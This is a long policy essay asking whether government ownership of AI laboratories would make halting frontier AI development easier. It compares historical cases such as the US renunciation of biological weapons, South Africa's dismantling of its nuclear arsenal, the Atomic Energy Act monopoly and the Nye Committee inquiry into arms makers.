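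A board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. It would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before a model's main training run, after that run, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. Work would stop unless a supermajority of the board approved that step.

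Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, and public ownership would not automatically bring the safeguards she describes. Congress would have to give the independent board its authority. Without that board, a president who could stop the project by order could also restart it. She also expects the project's incentives to favor people who are less cautious about the risks, and thinks that fear of a foreign rival could lead the project to accept some chance of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive.

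Most of these rules could also work without a takeover. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve any training run meant to produce a significantly more capable model while several companies remained in business. In another of its designs, a single government-backed project would do only the initial training, which is the most expensive stage, and the safety testing. It would then share models slightly behind the best with private companies to adapt and sell.

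### What ownership would add

Ownership would give a government some powers it doesn't have over private companies. Officials could learn directly what a model can do, control how staff used it before release, and order a halt without waiting for a company to comply or a court to rule. Most of the legal fight would happen during the takeover, rather than each time the government wanted to stop something. Avoiding those delays would be a serious advantage if a halt had to happen within hours.

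A government can restrain AI companies without owning them. To take over the whole industry, it would need authority to displace some of the richest companies in the country, the money to buy them or a lawful way to avoid paying, and a ban on private training to keep new firms out. A government that could get all of that could almost certainly pass a law to halt training instead. Sometimes it can restrain them with much less. In June 2026, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company suspended access to both models for all users, though the controls did not stop it from training new ones.

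The evidence from 2026 also does not suggest that state ownership would make the government more willing to exercise restraint. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as the kind of conflict that makes a takeover plausible, and a takeover for that reason would presumably end both bans. The same administration imposed the June export controls, so its officials did not oppose every restriction, but a state laboratory would have answered to the Pentagon, which wanted fewer.

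Partial ownership could further weaken the government's will to impose restraint by giving it money to lose. Its 10 percent stake in Intel rose in value from about $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, and Trump responded that he should have asked for more. A comparable stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would fall in value if officials ordered a long halt. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests that a limited public stake might give AI companies political cover, which may be one reason OpenAI offered one.

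The reason for a takeover would probably matter more than its legal form. If Congress nationalized the laboratories after a deadly accident, the new managers would have a mandate to be careful, at least for a while, and state ownership would help them carry it out. If Congress did so to beat China, the managers would still have the power to stop development but would be much less free to use it.

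## How governments gave up weapons they owned

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa took apart its nuclear bombs in 1990 and 1991. Each government owned the weapons, the plants that made them and the records of how to make more. Public ownership may have made it easier to give the weapons up, but both governments also had reason to think they could do without them, so the effect of ownership is hard to isolate.

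### Nixon's order of November 1969

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered a study of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) described it as the first such review in more than 15 years. The State and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies, the arms control agency and the White House science office worked on the study for over six months.

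The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), an admiring account, adds that Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, consulted his Harvard colleague Matthew Meselson. Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The National Security Council, where the president meets his senior foreign policy and defense advisers, overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need these weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons if attacked with them, but they could only advise the president.

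Kissinger signed the resulting directive, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), on 25 November. It committed the United States to giving up lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and confining its program to defensive research, such as immunization. It still allowed research into offensive uses of germs where defense required it. The secretary of defense was to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks, and a committee of senior officials would review the program every year.

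The order also left out toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, and Nixon extended the ban to them only on 14 February 1970. Even though the government owned the whole program, it needed two attempts to define what it was stopping.

Nixon could renounce the weapons without a new law, and he did so before the Senate approved the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Joining the protocol required the Senate's consent, which came only in December 1974.

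Congress had more influence over the disposal. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), a law approved six days before Nixon's order restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological agents, and Congress amended it the following October. The Army planned to destroy its stocks where they were. The disposal took about three years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program.

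Fort Detrick, in Maryland, had been the center of biological weapons research. Charles Senseney, an engineer there, later told a Senate committee that he and his colleagues cut up their delivery devices with hacksaws and melted them down while the Army was reducing its staff. Nixon turned much of the base over to cancer research. His directive preserved defensive work, and some weapons scientists stayed to do it, so the Nixon Foundation's claim that he stopped all research is wrong. At Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where the Army had produced and stored the weapons, the production buildings became a federal laboratory for studying toxic chemicals.

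The government paid for the disposal and the conversions, and some of its employees lost their jobs, but it had no private owner to compensate.

### South Africa's six bombs

In 1979 South Africa's government assigned Armscor, its state-owned armaments company, to design and build its nuclear bombs. The Atomic Energy Corporation, also state-owned, supplied the highly enriched uranium. Its head, Waldo Stumpf, later chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, and Stumpf (1995) described both programs in detail at a conference in Italy.

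By his account, Armscor finished its first device in December 1982 and then built less than one a year. In 1985 the government limited the arsenal to seven devices, and Armscor completed six of them. The program cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Even allowing for inflation, Anthropic took in more than that in a few days in the third quarter of 2026.

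F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. Stumpf's chronology of what followed is mostly one of orders and technical work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Soon after September 1989 | De Klerk orders an investigation into dismantling the weapons |
| November 1989 | He approves the first report in principle |
| 1 February 1990 | The plant that made the bomb uranium closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk confirms his instructions in writing |
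| July 1990 | Work begins on the first bomb |
| End of June 1991 | Dismantling is essentially complete |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last uranium from Armscor returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

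The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* dates the dismantling to early 1990. Stumpf ran the process, so his later dates are probably more reliable. They also don't quite fit de Klerk's assurance to parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty, because the last of the uranium came back eight weeks after it joined.

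The committee consisted of senior officials from the Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the armed forces, so the organizations losing the program had to end it. They may not have been enthusiastic, since the foreign ministry had written a memorandum in September 1988 about the two corporations' concerns over the treaty. But de Klerk appointed both the committee and a retired academic to audit its work. Armscor's corporate form gave it no independent power to refuse, and it kept its nuclear facilities after converting them to commercial use.

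De Klerk could end the state's own program and have the bombs taken apart by order, without a new law. Keeping private citizens from doing similar work required a statute, and in 1993 parliament made it a crime for any South African citizen to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or to help someone else do so.

Secrecy also protected the decision from public opposition. The government classified the dismantling as top secret, and parliament learned of the weapons about 21 months after the work was essentially complete. South African History Online reports that officials also destroyed about 12,000 documents, which people later described as an effort to stop a future government from rebuilding the bombs.

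The secrecy then made the renunciation hard to verify. By late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition movement, was accusing the government of hiding bomb material from inspectors. De Klerk acknowledged the pressure in his announcement. The ANC welcomed the announcement but wanted a full account of the program and its uranium before it would accept that the country had nothing to hide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. The IAEA spent nearly two years comparing the enrichment plant's records with the declared stocks before it accepted South Africa's account in September 1993.

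South Africa kept the uranium, under international inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each bomb held 50 to 60 kilograms, so the country still had enough for about six bombs.

### The toxin the CIA kept

Not everyone in the US government obeyed Nixon. In May 1975 CIA staff searching a small vault found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, a nerve poison, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Edward Schantz, the leading American expert on the toxin, estimated that the vault held about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced. The Senate committee investigating American intelligence agencies, led by Frank Church, held three days of hearings on the discovery and published them as *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic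 Agents* (1976).

The Army had kept a stock of germs and toxins for the CIA at Fort Detrick since the 1950s. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the work. According to William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, a middle-ranking branch chief talked to the officer in charge of the project and then moved the toxin to a CIA building in 1970, because he thought it senseless to destroy something so hard to make. Neither man told their immediate superior. When the branch chief later passed on an instruction to destroy the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick, he left out the toxin, which he had already moved.

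The witnesses gave conflicting accounts. Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, recalled giving an oral order to destroy the stock, according to Time. Nathan Gordon, who had headed the agency's Chemistry Branch, testified that nobody told him of any such instruction from the director or his deputy. Gordon also said that Senseney phoned from Fort Detrick to ask whether the CIA wanted the toxin. Senseney denied making the call and said the CIA had asked for it back.

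Secrecy made the order harder to carry out. Helms testified that Nixon's directive was too secret for the CIA to show to lower-level employees, including those who handled biological agents. Schantz, at the Defense Department, had seen essentially the same order spelled out and had no doubt that it covered shellfish toxin.

An unsigned CIA memorandum from February 1970 proposed a more elaborate evasion, which was to move the agency's germs and toxins to a private research center in Baltimore if the Defense Department destroyed its own stocks. The contractor had promised to store them for no more than $75,000 a year. The memorandum listed ten kinds of germs, including anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and six toxins, none of which appeared on the inventory that Fort Detrick had prepared for the disposal. Defense Department records indicate that the Army destroyed the germs and most of the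 toxins in 1970, so the plan was apparently not carried out. But it shows that officials considered using a private company to shield state weapons from a presidential order.

Church concluded that the case illustrated "how elusive the chain of command can be in the intelligence community." Even so, the government carried out much of the order. The Army destroyed an entire military arsenal, while the CIA kept a few bottles of toxin that could have killed many people one at a time but had little value in a war. The CIA itself found the toxin, after Colby had repeatedly told employees to report questionable activities and one of them mentioned the Fort Detrick project.

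Still, the toxin stayed hidden in a government building for five years. A similar lapse could matter more with AI. A few grams of toxin is a limited supply, but someone who kept a copy of a model's weights would have the whole model and could make more copies.

### Biopreparat

Around the time Nixon was closing the American program, the Soviet government decided to build a much more ambitious one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The program began around 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Soviet scientists were to use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war than natural ones.

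Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, the program's civilian component, which was also a state organization. The Communist Party leadership and the military's General Staff made the decisions, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how they were made. The Defense Ministry ran the larger part of the program itself, in still greater secrecy.

Unlike the CIA employees who had disobeyed their president, Biopreparat's employees were following orders. State ownership gave the Soviet leadership enough power to comply with the convention, but the leadership used that power to break it in secret for more than 15 years. A civilian institute that did real medical work also provided good cover for the weapons program.

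Soviet biologists also pushed for a weapons program. Zilinskas describes Soviet biology as backward at the time and says that biologists "play[ed] the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. They had no shareholders, but they wanted equipment and support for their field, and a weapons program was a way to get them. American officials may have unintentionally encouraged the Soviet program too. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped.

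President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive program in 1992 and admitted that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The order may not have fully succeeded. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have said that the program was only ever defensive, and the military's biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. Zilinskas believes that parts of the offensive program continue. His evidence for the Soviet period is uneven, because the official records are still secret and he relies largely on former Biopreparat scientists, who did not take part in the main decisions.

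### Ownership, usefulness and threat

Nixon's directive contains some of the best evidence against ownership as the main explanation. On the same day he gave up biological weapons, he kept chemical ones, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The government owned both arsenals, and he gave up the one his advisers thought the country did not need.

The review in Issues in Science and Technology describes the biological program as reaching fruition, after 25 years of effort, when Nixon ended it, so the weapons probably worked. But commanders had little use for a weapon whose effects they could not predict, and the administration gave unpredictability as one of its reasons for ending the program. The United States could also deter an attack with its nuclear arsenal. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National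 Security Archive, which is weak evidence that neither man thought he was giving up much.

The Soviet government also owned its biological weapons, but it expanded its program. Its leaders expected genetic engineering to make the weapons more valuable, and perhaps believed that the Americans were still making theirs.

South Africa's government gave up its bombs after the threat it faced changed, though it had owned them throughout. It had never planned to use them in battle because it expected massive international retaliation. Instead, it planned to keep outsiders guessing about whether it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would reveal the weapons to powers such as the United States, hoping they would intervene. Cuba had up to 50,000 soldiers in nearby Angola. In 1985 the government reviewed the program and kept it. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw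 its troops. In Stumpf's account, by late 1989 the bombs were superfluous and could become a liability, and joining the treaty promised to help end the country's isolation.

Stumpf was defending a program he had helped run, and his explanation leaves out the possibility that officials may have wanted to keep the bombs from the next government. De Klerk's government was moving toward elections that would probably bring the ANC to power, and with it control of the bombs. The destruction of the documents suggests that officials cared about what their successors would inherit. If so, state ownership contributed to the decision, but in a way that has no close parallel at a private laboratory, whose owners keep it when the government changes.

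None of the three governments gave up a weapon that its leaders still considered important. Both explanations therefore predict success in the successful cases, so these cases cannot show that ownership makes it easy for a government to scrap a weapon it values. They do give some support to the narrower premise that governments can usually make their own agencies obey. De Klerk closed the enrichment plant within five months of taking office, and Nixon's order eliminated an arsenal in about three years, with one known exception in a CIA vault. A private owner could have demanded payment or sued to keep its plant open, and might have delayed either decision for years. Once the two presidents had decided they could do without the weapons, government ownership probably made it faster and cheaper to get rid of them.

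## The US Atomic Energy Act and the state nuclear monopoly

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August, gave the government ownership of all American bomb material and nearly every plant that could make it. The act also created the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, to run what the Army had built during the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), one commissioner remarked that Congress had never given a peacetime agency such sweeping authority. If government ownership makes a technology easier to restrain, the act is the obvious law to copy.

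### How the Act worked

Under section 4 of the Act, only the Commission could own a plant for producing fissionable material. This material included plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Congress exempted research facilities that the Commission judged unable to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Outside research, anyone who wanted to build or sell production equipment had to get a license first.

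Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later, and required it to pay the previous owners just compensation. A university could keep plutonium in its laboratory with the Commission's permission, but could not own it. The Commission had to supply researchers and could supply doctors, though never with enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who broke its safety rules. Congress also banned private imports and exports of fissionable material, as well as any direct or indirect part in producing it abroad, so an American company could not avoid the monopoly by building its plant in Canada.

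The Act regulated uranium and thorium more lightly. Private companies could still mine them, but once the ore had left the ground they needed a license to transfer, receive or export more than trivial amounts. The Commission could guarantee prices to miners, and it could not demand reports that would discourage prospecting. Congress wanted more uranium, so the licenses were meant to control where it went without limiting how much companies mined.

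Under section 4(c)(2), the president decided at least once a year how much fissionable material the Commission's plants would produce. Section 6 allowed the Commission to make weapons only with the president's express consent, which he also had to renew at least once a year, so the legal authority to build more bombs would lapse if he did nothing.

Civilian uses faced a slower procedure. When the Commission thought an industrial use of atomic energy was practical, section 7 required it to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president sent the report to Congress, and the Commission could not license the use until Congress had been in session for another 90 days, which gave legislators time to forbid it before anyone could sell it. The Commission also had to refuse a license, or attach conditions, if the activity might help a company gain a private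 monopoly.

Under Section 8, any provision of the Act would lose its force if it conflicted with a treaty that the Senate later approved or another international agreement that Congress approved. In March 1946 an American policy committee had proposed, in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that a United Nations commission take charge of atomic energy worldwide. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History attributes the failure of the negotiations that followed partly to American reluctance to hand over atomic secrets and partly to the discovery of Soviet spying.

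The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2002) describes restricted data as a new legal category of secret information in 1946. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission had cleared for publication. The category applied regardless of where the information came from, so a scientist who worked out such information alone in a private laboratory had also produced restricted data. Lawyers now call this kind of information "born secret."

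Anyone who passed on restricted data to help a foreign nation could go to prison for 20 years. If the person intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Contractors and licensees could not give employees access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated the employees' character, associations and loyalty and the Commission had cleared them.

Section 11 of the Act barred new patents on inventions that were useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It also revoked existing ones, with compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to describe it to the Commission or in a patent application, normally within 60 days. Owners of important civilian patents kept them but could be required to license them for a reasonable royalty.

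The government could take over property before settling a dispute about compensation. The Commission set the compensation for property it seized, and an owner who rejected the amount received half of it and could sue for more. When the government went to court to condemn property, it could take possession as soon as it filed the petition.

### Why Congress accepted a monopoly

Under the Act, the government mostly took charge of what it already owned. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, notes that the Army's Manhattan Engineer District had run the entire atomic energy program until then. Section 9 moved the plants, weapons, material, data and contracts from one part of the government to another. In January 1947 the Commission took over a complex spread across thirteen states, along with thousands of soldiers, officials and contractors' employees.

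There was also almost no private industry to displace. No company sold nuclear electricity, and section 7 treated practical industrial uses as still in the future. A few people held patents or ore that the Commission might want, but nobody had a large business to lose.

The companies that ran the plants had never owned them, and section 4 let the Commission continue their contracts. The companies had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. Contractor operation is still the norm. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, counts more than 95,000 contractors at the Energy Department's national laboratories in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. He writes that they are supervised, "at least theoretically," by some 14,000 federal officials.

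Much of the argument in 1946 was about who within the government should be in charge. A War Department draft, the May-Johnson bill, would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further development, with limited nonprofit research. Most Manhattan Project scientists opposed it. The physicist Enrico Fermi said scientists could not work for the government unless research was free from outside control. The scientists formed a federation to lobby for civilian control, and Congress settled on a compromise bill by Senator Brien McMahon. Under it, a military committee could advise the Commission but had no final authority.

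The scientists had some bargaining power because the government still needed them. In the final law, Congress told the Commission to support independent research and exempted much of that research from licensing. But the scientists did not own the plants, and no investors stood to lose them. A similar law for AI would have to take models and machines from the companies that own them and earn billions of dollars with them.

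### From ownership to licensing

The full monopoly lasted only eight years. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, so there was less reason for absolute secrecy, and President Eisenhower was promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy abroad. That year Congress rewrote the Act to let private companies build, own, and run reactors under license. The government kept title to the enriched uranium used as fuel, which the new law called "special nuclear material."

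Ten years later Congress ended that requirement as well. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry, but said the government would keep the necessary control. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the Commission's power to regulate the material and the plants to protect security, health and safety.

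The government also lifted some of the secrecy. In 1955 it acknowledged only its interest in controlled fusion reactors and the locations of the work. By 1959 it had declassified everything about the fusion program, according to the Department of Energy.

Through these changes, the government gave up ownership of the civilian industry but kept the power to restrain it, along with its monopoly on weapons. A company still needed a license to run a reactor or hold its fuel, and in 1977 the government halted commercial reprocessing of spent fuel without first taking over the industry.

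### The arsenal under the monopoly

The official stockpile figures for the years up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). Figures for later years come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), published by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons.

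| Year | Warheads in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1956 | 3,692 |
| 1959 | 12,298 |
| 1961 | 22,229 |
| 1964 | 29,463 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |

No company owned a bomb or a plant that made bomb material, and weapons production needed the president's consent every year. The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly gave Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson the power to stop production, but none of them wanted to, and all four gave their consent.

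The government built only four nuclear weapons in 1947, during what the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes as a postwar lull. The lull ended after Truman committed the United States to containing communism and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Soviets held their first nuclear test in 1949, and the American stockpile grew about sevenfold over the next four years.

The monopoly made it easy for a president to cut production. In his January 1964 State of the Union address, Johnson announced that the government would reduce its output of enriched uranium by 25 percent and shut down four plutonium reactors, and no private owner could sue to keep them open. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) described the cutback's impact in its next annual report to Congress. The stockpile still grew for three more years, because the government could keep building warheads while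 it made less new material.

Much deeper cuts came with the end of the Cold War. According to NNSA, the stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 a year later, and stood at 3,748 in September 2023. These figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so they track when the government took weapons out of service rather than when it destroyed them. The government owned the whole arsenal throughout its roughly 3,500-fold growth and its later 88 percent decline, so ownership cannot explain either change. The foreign threat changed, and so did officials' opinion of how many weapons it required. We cannot tell from these figures whether private bomb makers would have pushed the number even higher.

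### Applying the Act to AI

The nearest equivalent of a plutonium plant is a data center with enough specialized chips to train a frontier model. Such sites are large and use a lot of electricity, so a government could find them. Congress could also copy the exemption for research by leaving alone any group of machines too small to train a dangerous model within a reasonable time. But as training methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold.

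Data centers also have many more uses than plutonium plants. Hanford existed to make plutonium for the government. SpaceX's machines serve both its own AI business and its competitors, and the same chips can be used to train a model or answer customers' questions. If Congress banned private ownership of large data centers, the government would take over much ordinary computing as well as frontier training. Congress could avoid this by regulating training runs instead of data centers, but that would be a licensing system rather than a state monopoly on the facilities.

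Model weights are the best match for fissionable material, because they are what a thief or a foreign government would most want. Congress could give the government title to the weights and let the company keep using them on conditions, as the Commission did with a university's plutonium. Title to plutonium was useful partly because inspectors could measure its quantity, as they later did with South Africa's uranium. But a company that surrendered a model's weights could secretly keep a perfect copy, and no official could recall weights the public had already downloaded.

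The ban on production abroad would be easier to apply to AI. Congress could forbid American companies to train frontier models in other countries, either directly or through a partner. That would close an obvious way around a domestic halt, although it would not bind foreign companies.

Chips could be regulated like uranium ore, since they are physical goods from a narrow supply chain and a government could license their transfer. Training data would be poorly suited to this approach. Much of it is text that anyone can copy, so a license requirement for every transfer would be almost impossible to enforce.

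Congress could require background checks before anyone worked with frontier weights or unpublished training methods. In 1946 such checks applied largely to scientists and engineers who had already worked on a secret military project, and Congress let them keep their access while the FBI completed the checks. AI companies would impose them on people hired for commercial work, and some of those employees would refuse or fail.

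Neither version could force anyone to stay, but under section 4 there was no private plutonium maker for departing physicists to join. The personnel controls therefore depended on the government's control of the plants. An AI researcher who left over a background check could continue the work at any company the law did not cover.

The Act's legal category of "restricted data" would be harder to recreate for AI. In 1946 much of the sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons came from a secret government project, but researchers have published the basic methods of modern AI, and companies in several countries use them. A new secrecy law could cover only later discoveries, many of which companies already hide from one another as trade secrets.

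Existing nuclear secrecy law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could be communicating restricted data, even if it had assembled the answer from public sources. If anyone could extract such information from published weights, the weights might be secret as soon as training put it there. A company that kept its weights private and filtered the model's answers might have to worry only about the answers.

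Zhang and Henderson think that officials could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and that the Atomic Energy Act might already prohibit the release of some capable models. Their reading relies heavily on one case from 1979, in which a judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The Act also covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. Zhang and Henderson question whether secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to work out nuclear secrets.

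The patent rules would help least. Revoking a patent stops the owner from excluding others, which leaves more people free to use the invention. In 1946 this did not encourage private plutonium production, because Congress had banned that separately. AI companies could also keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. The duty to report inventions would be more useful, because officials would learn about advances in training that companies now keep secret.

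Some of the Act's procedures would be easier to copy than its rules about property. Congress could make permission for the largest training runs expire every year unless the president renewed it. Judging by the stockpile figures, this would probably achieve little under presidents who wanted more powerful models. The 90-day wait would suit a new use of AI, but it would come too late for the many uses that businesses already depend on. A clause like section 8 would be simple to include and would let a later treaty override a domestic law without a separate vote to repeal it.

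### A model and a warning

Poneman considers the Manhattan Project a poor guide to AI because most of the people, intellectual property and investment in AI are in the private sector. He still thinks Congress should learn from the 1954 Atomic Energy Act and pass comprehensive rules for the deployment, use and export of AI while the technology is young. He argues that the internet grew without such a framework, and that adding security afterwards has been difficult and expensive. Poneman knows the nuclear rules from both government and industry, but he ran a uranium enrichment company until 2023, so he also has reason to think well of them.

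In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also recommend the 1954 law as a model for AI regulation. They favor it because it let private companies develop nuclear technology commercially under a single federal regulator. Their main concern is keeping the United States ahead of a rival great power, and they want regulation that encourages commercial development.

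All three writers favor the 1954 law that opened the nuclear industry to private companies over the earlier law that had closed it. In 1954, however, the government was loosening its control over an industry that barely existed, and it still owned all the fuel. A company needed both a license and enriched uranium from the Commission to start a reactor. An AI regulator would face companies that already had chips, finished models and paying customers. It could copy the 1954 licensing system, but it would lack the bargaining power the government had then.

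James Erwin, of the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, uses the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalizing AI in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He was responding in 2023 to a proposal that the government own AI infrastructure and private companies operate it. He says the Commission put weapons ahead of electricity, lied about its bomb tests, and had such a bad environmental record that the government abolished it in the 1970s. He also claims, without offering evidence, that peaceful nuclear power could have brought electricity costs close to zero.

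From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it had to both encourage and regulate private nuclear power. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls this dual role difficult and often controversial. In 1974, Congress moved regulation to a separate agency. An AI commission that built its own models while supervising everyone else's would have the same conflict, and it would probably be worse if officials believed they were in a race.

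If the Commission held back civilian nuclear power, as Erwin complains, then state ownership restrained civilian use of the technology while the government built tens of thousands of bombs. A state AI monopoly with the same priorities could keep powerful models away from businesses and hospitals, which people who want AI development to slow down might welcome, while the military developed its own as fast as it could.

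## Private arms makers and chemical firms in disarmament

Private companies have built much of the world's conventional weaponry, and between the world wars many people blamed them for obstructing disarmament. The members of the League of Nations agreed in Article 8 of its Covenant, reproduced by HistoryCentral, that private manufacture of munitions "is open to grave objections." The League's Council was to advise on how to prevent its "evil effects" while considering the needs of countries that had to buy their arms abroad.

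In 1921 a League of Nations subcommittee listed the objections to private arms manufacture, which the Covenant had left unstated. The subcommittee had heard no evidence, as the British government pointed out in a statement printed in the League's *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), but critics of the arms trade often quoted the list as a set of findings. The usual charges were that arms makers stirred up war scares, bribed officials, controlled newspapers and formed rings to raise prices. In the mid-1930s, official inquiries in the United States and Britain examined these charges, and France nationalized part of its arms industry.

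### The Nye Committee

The Senate set up its inquiry in 1934 under Gerald Nye, a North Dakota Republican. His committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Much of its best evidence came from the companies' own letters.

The Nye Committee unanimously found no case of a munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and many cases of companies opposing one (*Nye Committee Report, 1936*, reprinted by Ruhr-Universität Bochum). When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, a vice president of Electric Boat, which sold submarines to Peru, complained to a colleague at Chile's supplier about the State Department's "pernicious activities." A Boeing agent in China reported that selling ten planes to the government in Canton had stimulated sales to the rival government in Nanking. The committee also found that almost every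 company it investigated had at times won foreign business by what amounted to bribery, but it did not find that arms makers alone had started any war.

The most famous case was the Geneva naval conference of 1927. The US Navy had just given three shipbuilders $53.7 million of cruiser work, and they would have lost much of it if the conference had succeeded. The shipbuilders secretly employed a lobbyist, William Shearer, who described his campaign at Geneva as "fast and vicious" and claimed credit when the talks failed. Shearer had good reason to exaggerate his influence, and the conference might well have failed without him because Britain and the United States disagreed about how many cruisers each needed.

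Shearer also testified that an American admiral had urged him to go to Geneva, and he had confidential Navy information there. The senators saw signs that the Navy was using the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. If so, public ownership of the shipyards would have removed the companies' motive for opposing a treaty, but not the Navy's. Five years before the Geneva conference, the Washington naval conference had stopped a naval race even though private American yards were building warships at the time.

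Companies sometimes knew more than the government. In 1924 German firms began making and exporting military powder in violation of the peace treaty. The American company du Pont and its British counterpart, Nobel, knew about this but did not tell the State Department. Du Pont officials later explained that the British and German chemical companies had close commercial ties.

### The split over government ownership

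In the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), all seven senators supported at least strict regulation. Nye and three others recommended that the government own enough plants to build all its warships, gun forgings, projectiles and armor plate, and to produce the powder, rifles and machine guns the Army needed.

The majority's main reason was that companies could easily evade regulation. In 1934 Congress had limited profits on naval ships to 10 percent of the contract price. Shipbuilders and their suppliers soon met to discuss how to count their costs, and the president of Sperry Gyroscope predicted that if they all followed the same rules, the tax authorities "would have a hard time resisting it." The Navy had no staff to examine the companies' costs. The majority also thought that controlling the companies' foreign business would in effect mean controlling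 their management, and that the government could not do this successfully while the companies were privately owned.

The other three senators thought government ownership would lead to more arms. They expected towns with government plants to demand full production regardless of the country's defense needs. A plant working below capacity would also have higher costs per gun, which would give officials another reason to keep it busy. And if all production moved to government plants, private industry would be less able to help in a war.

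The majority left aircraft out of its plan because aircraft design was still changing quickly, while guns and armor were more standardized. By that test, frontier AI would be a poor candidate for public ownership. Congress did not adopt the plan, but it required arms makers to register with the State Department and get a license for every export.

Many of the committee's complaints about corporate power were about a time when the government wanted more weapons. During the First World War, Bethlehem Steel could insist on large profits because, as a court official later concluded, the government had no power to make an unwilling company build ships. A government that wants fewer warships can stop ordering them, and a shipyard has few other buyers. The findings are therefore better evidence that arms makers tried to weaken governments' will to disarm than that they could defy a government that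 had decided to disarm.

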